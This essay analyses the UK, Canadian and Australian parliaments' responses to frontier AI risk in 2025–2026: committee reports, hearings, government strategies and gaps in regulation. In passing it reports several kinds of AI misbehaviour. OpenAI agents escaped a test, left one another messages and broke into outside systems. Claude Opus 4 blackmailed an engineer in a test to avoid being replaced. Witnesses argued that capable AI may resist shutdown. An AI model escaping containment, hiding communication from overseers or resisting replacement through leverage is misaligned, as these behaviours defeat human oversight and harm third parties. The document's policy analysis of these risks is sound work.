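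The inquiry that Byrne announced has no planned end, whereas a normal inquiry gathers evidence on one set of questions and closes after publishing a report. Byrne's inquiry will issue calls for evidence on particular points and return to ministers and companies to check whether they have kept their commitments. This format suits a subject in which the facts change within months. The inquiry published its first report five weeks after the hearing.

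### *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Seven of its eleven members are MPs from Labour, the governing party. The report's title reflects its argument to ministers, who had just offered Parliament a bill on regulation for growth. It argues that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, the top of an OECD estimate, but only if people and businesses trust it enough to adopt it. The committee also hopes that Britain can sell AI testing and assurance abroad.

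The argument from trust is politically useful, but it is a weak reason to act on catastrophic risk. A firm considering an AI system for its accounts department will ask whether it is accurate and keeps data private, but has little reason to ask how the developer's unreleased models behave in tests. Customers could trust the products completely while the danger inside the laboratories grew, so the case for the committee's more demanding proposals has to rest on the danger itself.

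The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. The most basic is that the government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Developers now decide this for themselves, and the committee wants the government to decide instead and answer to Parliament for the decision. An MP who found Kokotajlo's warning exaggerated could still support this. The threshold will be difficult to define, though. Regulators can set numerical limits for a nuclear plant because engineers can estimate how often its parts fail, but nobody has comparable figures for a model that might deceive its overseers.

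The committee wants statutory powers of access to models, which would have allowed AISI to test the one Anthropic kept back. It also wants independent verification of companies' safety claims, which requires more than access to a finished model. For example, if a company says its staff review everything its AI agents do, an outsider can check the claim only by seeing the company's records.

Its call for controls on training, internal use and containment is the most directly relevant to loss of control. A law that applied only when a company released a product would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which escaped during a test. Nor would it cover a model that a company never sold but used to build its successor. But containment rules, like Sobel's ban, would not apply to a test in California.

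The committee would also require developers to produce evidence of safety before a release, showing that they had looked for problems. AISI now has to find a model's problems itself, usually in limited time. Deciding what evidence to accept would be difficult. If Yoshua Bengio is right that developers have no convincing technical answer to catastrophic risk, a strict standard would stop the release of the most capable models, while a lenient one would let developers pass by producing good paperwork.

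The events of 2026 give the clearest support to mandatory incident reporting, which Onwurah had already asked about in her letter. An OpenAI team first saw the agents' messages nearly two months before the company's public admission. A legal duty to report would place little burden on honest companies, but they could report only what they noticed, and OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in.

A report is of limited use if the government cannot act on it. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's, and it listed the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment as one of the gaps.

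The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, mainly those of open-weight models. British law can probably do least in this area. Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. Britain could restrict how British companies use downloaded models, but that would not stop anyone who intended to misuse them.

The last two gaps are liability and whistleblowing. Clear rules on who pays for harm would give developers a financial reason to be careful, although the incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes, because no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Better protection for whistleblowers might lead employees to give warnings like Kokotajlo's while they still work at the company, though a British law would mainly help people employed in Britain.

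### Five approaches and the question of a regulator

The committee thought no single law could close all these gaps, so it proposed five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new legislation would fit together.

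The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting of these for catastrophic risk. Targeted rules are easier to write and enforce, but legislators have to foresee the danger, and few would have thought to prohibit agents from leaving one another messages during a test. A general duty would make developers responsible for looking for such dangers. British law already takes this approach to workplace safety, where employers must protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors and courts have spent fifty years working out what that means. Frontier AI developers would face the same vagueness at first, with much less time to resolve it.

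Digital rights and criminal law offer less protection against catastrophic risk. A right to a remedy helps someone whom an AI system has wrongly refused a loan, but only after the harm has occurred. Criminal penalties might deter a person who wants help with a weapon, but people could lose control of an AI system without anyone committing a crime. The convention could matter most, but the committee postponed it. *Guardrails for growth* deals mainly with domestic measures, and alongside it the committee published a call for evidence on how Britain might secure a convention during its 2027 G20 presidency.

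The committee describes AISI as "not a regulator" and says its voluntary access and its ability to attract talent both need protecting. That is a reason to give the new enforcement powers to a separate body, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed. Engineers at a company may speak more freely to researchers who cannot fine them, and researchers may prefer testing models to preparing court cases. But a new regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and the obvious place to recruit them is AISI. It would also have to rely on AISI's tests, and companies would soon learn that anything they showed the researchers might reach the regulator.

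### Burnham's four principles

By convention the government has until mid-January 2027 to reply formally to the report. Burnham gave a first answer on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other Commons committees question the prime minister. He read aloud two passages from a letter by AISI's directors dated 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

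In the letter, the directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without any human involvement. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The warning came from the government's own testers, and Burnham told the MPs that the prospect of recursive self-improvement appeared to have come much closer in recent months.

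He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One recent attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham thought its speed suggested the use of AI tools. The rise may partly reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI, though it is too steep to be easily explained that way. These attacks are evidence of misuse, but they offer little evidence about whether AI might escape control, which was the main subject of AISI's letter.

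Burnham offered four principles as the start of an international conversation. First, people should keep control of AI at every level and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and Burnham suggested these experts might be embedded in the laboratories. Fourth, AI should be a force for good, which he took to include keeping models out of the hands of bad actors. He hopes to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" among G20 members at their summit in November 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

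At home, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement gives one total for all three purposes, so it does not show how much AISI's testers will get, and funding alone would not give them a right of entry.

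When asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham said that common international principles should come first. Ten days earlier, the government had given a similar answer to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers chaired by Alex Sobel, the sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence. The committee's September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), had called for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to risk. In its reply, the government stressed the role of existing regulators.

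A country can legislate while it negotiates an international agreement. There is a reasonable case for putting the agreement first, since British rules would reach only part of the industry and a law written now might need rewriting once the G20 had settled on standards. But the summit is a year away, and Burnham himself accepted that safeguards might have to start before it. A government that had already made developers report incidents could show other states that the rule works, and would still have that rule if the talks failed.

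### The cyber bill and the missing shutdown power

The only relevant legislation the government has promised to pass is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, the firms that run computer systems for other organisations. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for breaking the rules.

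These duties fall mainly on the organisations an AI system might attack. If a developer's agents broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, but the developer would have no matching duty, as a developer, to report that its test had gone wrong. A data centre would have duties because of the services it provides, whatever models its customers were training there. According to Business Quarter, Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI, though it contains mechanisms for adding further requirements later. Ministers could use these mechanisms to strengthen cyber defences fairly quickly, but the mechanisms would be a poor substitute for a law on what developers may build and release.

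Sobel had tried to add such a shutdown power to the bill with his "kill switch" amendment, meant to protect critical national infrastructure from autonomous AI. The amendment had not succeeded in the Commons by July, when he urged the Lords to take it up in the autumn. The government's plans of 30 November did not include it. Ministers did promise a separate amendment committing them to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. That review is sensible after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

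A shutdown power would be easiest to use on a model running in a British data centre. If the model ran on American servers, ministers could cut off British users but could not shut it down. They would also hesitate to use the power if hospitals and banks relied on the model, so the power would need backup arrangements to be credible. These are reasons to draft it carefully and before an emergency.

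### What the principles leave without a law

Burnham's principles overlap a good deal with the gaps the committee identified, as Byrne told him at the hearing. But the principles describe how developers ought to behave, while most of the gaps concern what happens if they do not.

| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest of Burnham's principles | What would still need a law |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | None | Limits that bind developers |
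| Access to models | Independent checks | A right to demand a model for testing |
| Verification of safety claims | Independent checks | A duty to open company records |
| Training, internal use and containment | Human control | Containment rules with penalties |
| Safety evidence before release | Openness about risks | A duty to submit the evidence |
| Incident reporting | Openness about risks | A deadline, and a penalty for silence |
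| Power to halt deployment | Human control | An authority able to give the order |
| Irreversible release | AI for good | Conditions on publishing model weights |
| Liability and redress | None | Rules on who pays |
| Whistleblowers | None | Protection against retaliation |

Some of these measures can be introduced by agreement. Companies already submit models to AISI, report some incidents and give outsiders access, and Burnham's pressure may persuade them to do more. The government could also publish its own definition of unacceptable risk now, although developers would be free to ignore it. But no voluntary arrangement can give anyone the power to halt deployment against a developer's wishes, and a company that promises to protect whistleblowers can withdraw the promise after a damaging disclosure.

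The principle of human control is the vaguest. Burnham said that "we" need to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, but "we" could mean the developer's engineers or the state. OpenAI's engineers did intervene in July, after the damage was done. If Burnham meant that the state should be able to intervene, his own cyber bill does not give it that power.

METR, one of the two organisations that had examined the OpenAI incident, had also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic had redacted parts of the published report. Byrne asked for the full version on 27 November and raised the redactions with Burnham three days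 later. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the laboratories directly and that even they were worried about the pace.

Anthropic refused the request on 4 December. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland said the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. It also mentioned that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had that week proposed five principles for AI safety legislation. Anthropic therefore withheld the evidence from a legislature while conceding that the findings were serious and that a law was needed.

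The company's reason has some merit, since publishing techniques that speed up AI research could worsen the problem the committee is worried about. But it is a much weaker reason against showing the report to MPs in private. Byrne made that point the same day in his reply, also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His committee can formally order documents, but the Commons has few practical means of punishing a company that refuses.

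## Canada: committee hearings on superintelligence

Canada has come closer than Britain to passing a general AI law. Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The bill lapsed in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session.

The act focused on "high-impact" AI systems, which the government would define later by regulation. A company responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, monitor it, keep records and tell the minister about serious harm. If the system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using or supplying it. In November 2023, the government proposed amendments that would also have required developers of general-purpose systems to assess likely harms and test their safeguards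 before release.

Those amendments would have covered frontier models, though catastrophe was not the drafters' main concern. The original text defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. It did not require developers to check whether people could lose control of a system. It also exempted AI under the control of the defence minister and the intelligence agencies, an exemption that Alex Sobel's British bill would not make.

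In October 2024 one MP told the House that almost every kind of civil society group, as well as academics and businesses, had criticised both the bill's AI provisions and its privacy provisions, according to openparliament.ca (2024), which republishes parliamentary records. Many members wanted to split the bill so they could study the two subjects separately.

### A study that began with extinction

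On 17 September 2025, the House of Commons ethics committee agreed to a study of AI proposed by Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP. The committee usually deals with privacy, access to information and conflicts of interest. Thériault told colleagues he had been astonished by a statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

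The committee's first witnesses, who appeared on 26 November, disagreed on most points. One was Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has studied the control of advanced AI since 2000. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025) for that day, he said that if companies kept racing towards superintelligence with methods like today's, the default outcome would be loss of control and probably human extinction.

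Bourgon mainly argued that a capable system would find certain things useful whatever its goal. It cannot finish a task if someone switches it off, it can usually do more with more resources, and it will fail at its present goal if someone gives it a new one. It might therefore resist shutdown without any human-like wish to survive. This explains how an ordinary goal could lead to dangerous behaviour, but it does not show that trained models will pursue their goals so single-mindedly. Thériault cited as an example a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, though Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options. Bourgon called the behaviour of current systems concerning but not catastrophic.

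The other witness, Antoine Guilmain, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, warned MPs that newer, faster and heavier laws are not necessarily better. He wanted Parliament to look for gaps in existing law before adding to it. He said the latest version of the lapsed act referred to future regulations at least 70 times in 20 pages. He also described a small-town gym that wanted AI to give its members feedback on their movements, and said the EU's AI Act would overwhelm the owner with assessments and paperwork. However, the EU reserves most of those duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and the gym's system would probably not qualify. A gym's compliance burden also has little bearing on what a law should require of OpenAI.

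Guilmain made a stronger point when he said that he could not define superintelligence and doubted that legislators should put a moratorium on something they could not define. Sobel later tried to avoid this problem in a draft, with mixed results.

MPs' questions did not divide neatly by party. Among the Conservatives, Michael Barrett asked whether preventing the worst case required a moratorium, Michael Cooper worried about the cost of European-style rules, and Gabriel Hardy asked why AI was different from cars or the internet, which had also frightened people. Bourgon replied that some past warnings had been right, notably those about nuclear weapons, and that AI could automate automation itself.

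Abdelhaq Sari, from the governing Liberals, asked whether it would be better to regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it, which is much the same approach British ministers take. His colleague Leslie Church asked about product liability and preventing harm. Bourgon thought liability would help but would be hard to apply sector by sector, since a model that helps find new drugs might also help someone make a biological weapon. Another Liberal, Gurbux Saini, asked which government Canada should learn from. Both witnesses suggested the UK, Bourgon because of its AI Security Institute and Guilmain because of its approach to regulation, which peers in London criticised two months later.

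Bourgon also suggested that the House ask the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath. The committee's Conservative chair, John Brassard, said it had contacted Canada's own AI minister eight or nine times without arranging a date for an appearance. A Canadian committee can invite ministers who sit in the House but cannot order them to attend.

### The Conjecture hearing

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety firm Conjecture, appeared on 1 December. Alfour had helped found ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted Sobel's bill, and Leahy advised it. Leahy recommended that Canada publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, begin negotiating an international ban, and prevent its development on Canadian soil (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). Lord Fairfax made the same three demands in the House of Lords five weeks later. The match is therefore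 better evidence of ControlAI's reach than of two parliaments independently arriving at the same view.

Alfour argued that Canada would lose nothing by banning superintelligence, because no country could control such a system and so none would gain by building one. Restricting its precursors would involve losses, since data centres have economic value and hacking skills have military value, so he wanted countries to restrict them together and share those losses. Another precursor, AI that conducts AI research without human oversight, has fewer other uses. His argument works if there is a clear line between superintelligence and the most profitable systems just below it. If the line is blurred, companies will stop well short of it to be safe, and the country with the ban will lose some of the benefits of those systems.

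Hardy asked about the danger that Canada would stop and other countries would take the lead, and the chair gave Alfour 20 seconds to answer. Hardy also compared AI with social media, which companies had developed faster than governments could respond. He seemed more worried than he had been the week before.

Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked how much Canada's new AI safety institute mattered and what it should measure. Alfour suggested measuring how few people it takes to develop AI, because a falling number would be a warning sign of recursive self-improvement. A year later, METR attempted a similar measurement when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But Alfour thought governments had measured enough to start acting, since models could already hack and persuade people well. Lapointe called the testimony "very disturbing" and asked whether global rules would produce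 better outcomes for everyone. Leahy and Alfour described the task as difficult but achievable.

### Present harms and future ones

On 26 January 2026, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, said he expected smarter-than-human AI to be possible in two to five years and called it the biggest threat to Canadians' safety. Barrett asked what evidence justified urgent federal action and how Parliament could avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié accepted that the harms so far did not in themselves justify a whole-of-government response, but said they mattered because of where they were heading (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026).

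This answer was honest, but it left him asking MPs to act on a forecast. Barrett concluded that Parliament might have to deal first with chatbots that had encouraged suicide and with sexual deepfakes of children. Cooper also asked how chatbots affect young people. These harms have identifiable victims, and a legislature can act on them within its own borders. Barrett had no comparable incident to consider, because OpenAI's agents did not break into Hugging Face until six months later.

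Sari asked about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run its own data and computing without depending on foreigners. Tessari L'Allié agreed that Canada needed its own data centres in case the United States cut off access. Thériault asked whether defending against ever more powerful systems was a losing strategy. Tessari L'Allié said that in the long run it was, and that only an international agreement could keep people safe. Domestic data centres would not protect Canadians from a system that escaped from an American laboratory.

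He proposed that Canada prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative. The plan has the advantage of not needing their agreement now, but it depends on a crisis bad enough to frighten both governments and mild enough for them to recover from.

### A prohibition by way of safety testing

Three academics appeared by video at the committee's next AI hearing (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal, had started the 2023 statement on extinction that Thériault quoted. He thought superintelligence was about five years away and told MPs that the risk should be every country's first foreign policy priority. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the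 dangers of advanced technology.

Tegmark complained that Canada regulated AI less than sandwiches. He said a health inspector could close a café with rats in its kitchen, but nobody could stop the owner from releasing a superintelligent system. He wanted companies to prove an AI product was safe before selling it, as drug companies must. Aguirre also wanted this kind of independent approval, which he thought would steer companies towards tools for particular purposes, such as detecting cancer, and away from general replacements for people.

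Krueger said existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and he did not expect more investment to change that soon. If he is right, no developer could meet a strict standard for the most capable models, and the proposed law would look like ordinary consumer protection but act as a moratorium on selling them in Canada. Tegmark seemed to accept this, saying that nobody could currently offer the necessary guarantees. Because the law would apply only to releases, it would not cover internal tests such as OpenAI's.

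Barrett asked Aguirre which guardrails were non-negotiable and what could change the industry's direction when customers were paying for its products. Lapointe noted that the committee had heard from only one woman on AI and asked whether women in the field saw the risks differently. Krueger attributed this to women's under-representation in AI and named several women who shared his concerns, including Ajeya Cotra, who later investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Lapointe also asked how governments could catch up with the companies' expertise. Krueger suggested giving independent experts details of how companies train and deploy their models, because companies no longer published most of their research.

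The witnesses who feared superintelligence wanted quite different things from Canada:

| Witness | Action within Canada | Action with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgon | Say publicly that the race is too dangerous; question company heads | Build the means to verify and enforce a halt |
| Leahy | Prevent the development of superintelligence | Negotiate a ban that also covers recursive self-improvement |
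| Alfour | Halt any superintelligence programmes | Regulate precursors jointly |
| Tessari L'Allié | Prepare workers and infrastructure; hold public hearings | Lay the groundwork for a treaty |
| Krueger | Require independent oversight of companies | Slow or pause development, if necessary by eliminating advanced chips |
| Aguirre | Support controllable tools; clarify liability; prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | None in his opening statement |
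| Tegmark | Require proof of safety before release | None in his opening statement |

Canada could adopt most of the measures in the middle column on its own, but a domestic ban would stop little because Canadian companies are not at the frontier of AI development. Tegmark's proposal would have the most immediate effect on foreign companies that wanted to keep selling in Canada. He predicted that they would threaten to leave and then stay, as OpenAI did in the EU.

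Yoshua Bengio was less confident when he appeared before senators in March. He said American companies might withhold their tools if Canada passed strong laws, because the country was too small to influence them. Meta's response to a 2023 law requiring large platforms to pay for news supports his view, since the company blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. But Google negotiated a payment and kept carrying news, so the outcome also depends on what compliance costs.

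Of the eight witnesses described here, all but Guilmain warned about superintelligence. These witnesses were not a representative sample of AI experts, and several belonged to organisations that exist to reduce this risk. The committee also heard from people with other concerns, including the federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, who appeared at the same meeting as Krueger. As of early December 2026, the committee does not appear to have published a report on the study, so it is unclear how much of the testimony its members accepted.

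### The industry committee

The House industry committee began its own study on 9 March and held its last hearing on 16 June. The study covered the opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in Canada's strategic industries, so witnesses had less reason to discuss extinction. Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer who wrote about the study for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, thought it lacked focus on AI safety. He was particularly disappointed that autonomous weapons came up only once, when Bengio testified.

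Bengio told the MPs that ethics and competitiveness did not conflict, because there was demand for responsible AI even in defence. He wanted developers to train models to respect legal limits, and governments to regulate autonomous weapons and cooperate on military uses. Ali Dehghantanha, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity, proposed a human-controlled checkpoint between each application and the AI model that powers it. An attacker using the model would have to get past the checkpoint. This could help with models that companies offer as an online service, but anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could leave out the checkpoint.

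Other witnesses focused on public trust. Teresa Scassa, a law professor, suggested a national body to coordinate regulation between Ottawa and the provinces. Michael Geist, also a law professor, proposed an AI Transparency Act. Such a law could help address frontier risk if it required developers to disclose their safety tests and incidents as well as their data practices. Giuliani expected the committee to report after the House returned in the autumn.

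### Hinton's "digital beings"

The Senate committees on transport and communications, human rights, and social affairs have also taken evidence on AI. In April a witness told a Senate committee that Ottawa should ban superintelligence to protect democracy and prevent human extinction, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026).

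The human rights committee's remit led it to study economic security, vulnerable groups and the right to work instead, according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) for 23 February. The executive summary of its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, begins with AI's potential benefits, such as higher productivity, then turns to jobs, discrimination and workplace surveillance. It calls the net effect on employment inconclusive but warns that there may be fewer entry-level jobs for young people.

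Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto professor whose research underlies modern AI, gave the most prominent warning when he testified to the social affairs committee on 26 February. He said an existential threat would arise when people create "digital beings that are more intelligent than us", and that nobody knew whether humans could stay in control. If researchers did not find a solution before then, he told senators, "I think we're toast". He was arguing for funding to research the problem. He also thought AI would make almost every industry more efficient.

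Other witnesses had more immediate concerns. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, described AI systems that had given wrong medical diagnoses and denied people housing and health benefits. Mark Schaan, a senior official at the federal industry department, said Canada was one of only four countries with a company developing large language models, but doubted that it could commercialise AI as fast as the United States. Alejandro Reyes of AI Safety Asia worried that an incident might cross borders faster than governments could respond. His point is relevant to catastrophic risk whether or not superintelligence is near, because a badly managed cyberattack or biological emergency could also cause enormous harm.

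### Seven recommendations

The Senate of Canada published the social affairs committee's interim report in June 2026, after six meetings with 29 witnesses. The report states that many experts had warned that advanced AI, as it approached superintelligence, "poses an existential threat to humanity". Its seven recommendations call for AI literacy, faster adoption, inclusion, preparation for job losses, a legal framework, data sovereignty and "human-centred" AI, but none mentions superintelligence or extinction.

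The endnote for the sentence about an existential threat cites three witnesses and one written submission. One witness, John Menezes of Bell Cyber, had made the narrower claim that some models were too powerful or unpredictable for broad release. The endnotes give only a selection of the evidence, so probably more than three of the 29 witnesses raised the threat. Even so, superintelligence took up a much smaller part of this study than of the ethics committee's early hearings, and Hinton's fame makes the gap between testimony and recommendations look larger than it is.

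One recommendation could still substantially reduce catastrophic risk. The committee wants the government to "urgently" create a legal framework that requires rigorous testing before deployment, with an independent regulator to enforce it. It also wants the precautionary principle to guide the law. Under the Canadian version of this principle, officials should not postpone decisions for lack of full scientific certainty where there is a risk of serious or irreversible harm. This is one way to resolve the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described, because a regulator could act before anyone had proved that a model would escape control. The report does not specify how much evidence a regulator would need to act.

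The committee left superintelligence itself for future study. One of its four priorities for that study is how countries could work together to manage and prepare for what it calls "the existential threat" that superintelligence might bring. A middle power can plan for an emergency without American or Chinese consent, so the committee could have included such planning in its recommendations. Its final report is due by 31 December 2026.

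### What the government has done

Canada has no binding rules designed for frontier AI. Since 2023, the government has asked developers of advanced generative systems to follow a voluntary code. Thériault told the ethics committee that the new AI minister had announced he would focus less on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits, and asked Bourgon whether this was naive. Bourgon said it depended on which kind of AI the minister meant. He supported using today's systems in science but thought it would be an extremely big mistake to trust companies to develop more powerful ones however they liked.

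In September 2025 the government appointed a task force and gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. Human rights groups and academics objected in an open letter that Canadians could not be sovereign over a technology if the law did not protect them from it, according to *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank.

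The strategy, *AI for All*, appeared on 4 June 2026. In the social affairs committee's summary, the strategy's closest approach to catastrophic risk is a commitment to work with other countries towards safe AI. The senators welcomed this commitment and the strategy's promises on jobs and priority sectors. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think Twice* quotes the strategy's conclusion that for the country to thrive, "Canadians need to trust in its promise". British MPs later based *Guardrails for growth* on a similar argument about trust and adoption, but used it to argue for binding powers over developers.

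Six days after the strategy, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would restrict social media for children under 16, require chatbot services to prevent access to harmful content, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. The bill addresses several of the harms Barrett and Cooper had raised. The senators noted that it was not meant to regulate AI more generally and said that other uses and risks still needed attention. The commission might eventually take on wider duties, and the committee suggested combining AI oversight in a single authority of this kind. As introduced, however, the bill would not require a frontier developer to report losing control of a model during testing.

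The strategy and the bill both came before the July break-in and before most of the committees had finished their work, so neither responds to these. The committees' work is also spread across at least seven parliamentary committees that have now examined AI. The House heritage committee recommended clear labels on AI-generated content in April, as reported in CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026), and the House science committee had its own study. Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*, reported on 1 December that MPs from several parties were interested in a new standing committee on AI. Such a committee could follow frontier risk continuously, as Liam Byrne's open-ended inquiry in London is meant to do, although it would still need ministers willing to appear.

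## Australia: two parliamentary inquiries and an OpenAI breach

Australia's Parliament has held two broad inquiries into AI since 2024. The government took 16 months to respond to the first, but it announced a regulator for frontier AI two weeks before the second reported. The government sped up partly because an OpenAI agent got into a government health website in June 2026, but Australian policy had started to change before anyone in Canberra knew about the agent.

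### The Senate inquiry of 2024

The Senate created its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party chaired it and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair, according to the membership list in the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The committee focused mainly on how Australians should use AI. Its interim report that October dealt with elections.

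Some people used the inquiry to raise larger dangers. Hunter Jay, a software engineer who runs the Sydney AI Safety Space, recommended in a short submission that Australia set up a safety institute. Greg Sadler testified on 16 August for Good Ancestors, a group that was campaigning for the same thing. Independent senator David Pocock cited Sadler's evidence in his additional comments to the final report. An institute was a modest request by then, since the UK, the United States and Japan already had one and Australia had signed a declaration in Seoul in May 2024 that supported creating more.

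The committee published its final report in November 2024. *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (Muscat, 2024) reports that the committee said AI could cause "catastrophic harm" because people do not fully understand what the technology can do. Muscat then listed social scoring, crime and facial recognition as concerns. These are serious but far less severe than mass death or loss of control, so the senators seem to have used "catastrophic" more loosely than the researchers who testified in Canada.

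The first of the 13 recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) was for a new law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The government had suggested such a law as one of three options in a consultation paper. The committee wanted the law to define high risk through general principles, with a list of examples that included general-purpose models such as large language models.

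That last point mattered most for frontier AI. A law on high-risk uses normally applies to the hospital or bank that uses a system, but listing the models themselves would have extended it to their developers. But it would also have put a small language model that summarises emails in the same category as the most capable system in the world, because the recommendation did not mention capability or training compute. The other ten recommendations dealt with domestic AI capability, workers, creators' rights, automated decisions and data centres, and none proposed a safety institute.

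The opposition's two senators on the committee, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, they called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but insisted that any framework should protect security and democratic institutions without getting in the way of AI's opportunities. Less than two years later, their side of politics asked for the second inquiry.

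### Sixteen months to an answer

Australian governments are supposed to answer Senate committees within three months, but this one replied on 1 April 2026, after winning another election. It had already settled the main question in December 2025, when it chose to rely on existing law in its National AI Plan. In its response, the Australian Government (2026) repeated that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It answered the recommendations in themed groups without accepting or rejecting each one, so readers had to infer that ministers had turned down the dedicated law.

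The campaigners did get their institute. It has A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models, advise ministers and regulators, and work with its counterparts abroad. But according to the response, it "will not be a regulator", so like the British institute it depends on developers' consent.

The response comes closest to catastrophic risk in a few lines about national security. The Department of Home Affairs expected AI to "almost certainly amplify and reshape existing national security risks" and possibly create new ones. The department was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, though the response does not describe what the group does. The government pointed to its general crisis management framework for dealing with an AI-related emergency.

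The government's response does not discuss loss of control. Officials knew about the subject, because the same document mentions Australia's contributions to the International AI Safety Report, which covers it at length. But the government was answering the Senate committee, whose main recommendations had not mentioned loss of control either, so it had little reason to address the subject. The committee had heard evidence on loss of control but left it out of those recommendations, as the Canadian Senate's report later did.

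The delay also left the response out of date in places. Its forecast that AI's largest effects on employment were not likely for at least a decade relied on an official study of the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The forecast concerned jobs, but forecasts of catastrophe also depend on how fast AI improves, and a three-year-old model is a poor guide to that.

In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay welcomed the institute but was disappointed by nearly everything else. He argued that ministers had ignored the two most important kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. He was especially worried about misuse involving engineered diseases and attacks on critical infrastructure, which he expected to become easier as more capable open-weight models appeared. He thought loss of control was possible within two to five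 years. He pointed out that a government responding to a report on nuclear power would discuss whether the reactors were safe. He added that Anthropic's chief executive was in Canberra on the day the response came out, telling the government that the cyber and biological risks were serious.

Jay was right about loss of control. He somewhat overstated his case on misuse, since the biology group and the government's work on protecting infrastructure both address it. He suggested that the institute do technical research and policy work as well as evaluate models. Seven months later, a government review asked the institute to consider its research capacity.

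### A committee the opposition asked for

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction on 15 July 2026, when he promised in a speech at the University of Sydney to legislate national standards for AI. A new Office of AI in his own department would draft the standards. ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the legislation should reach Parliament in early 2027. Albanese compared AI with social media and asked people to imagine that the world had limited those platforms a decade earlier, when it first understood their power.

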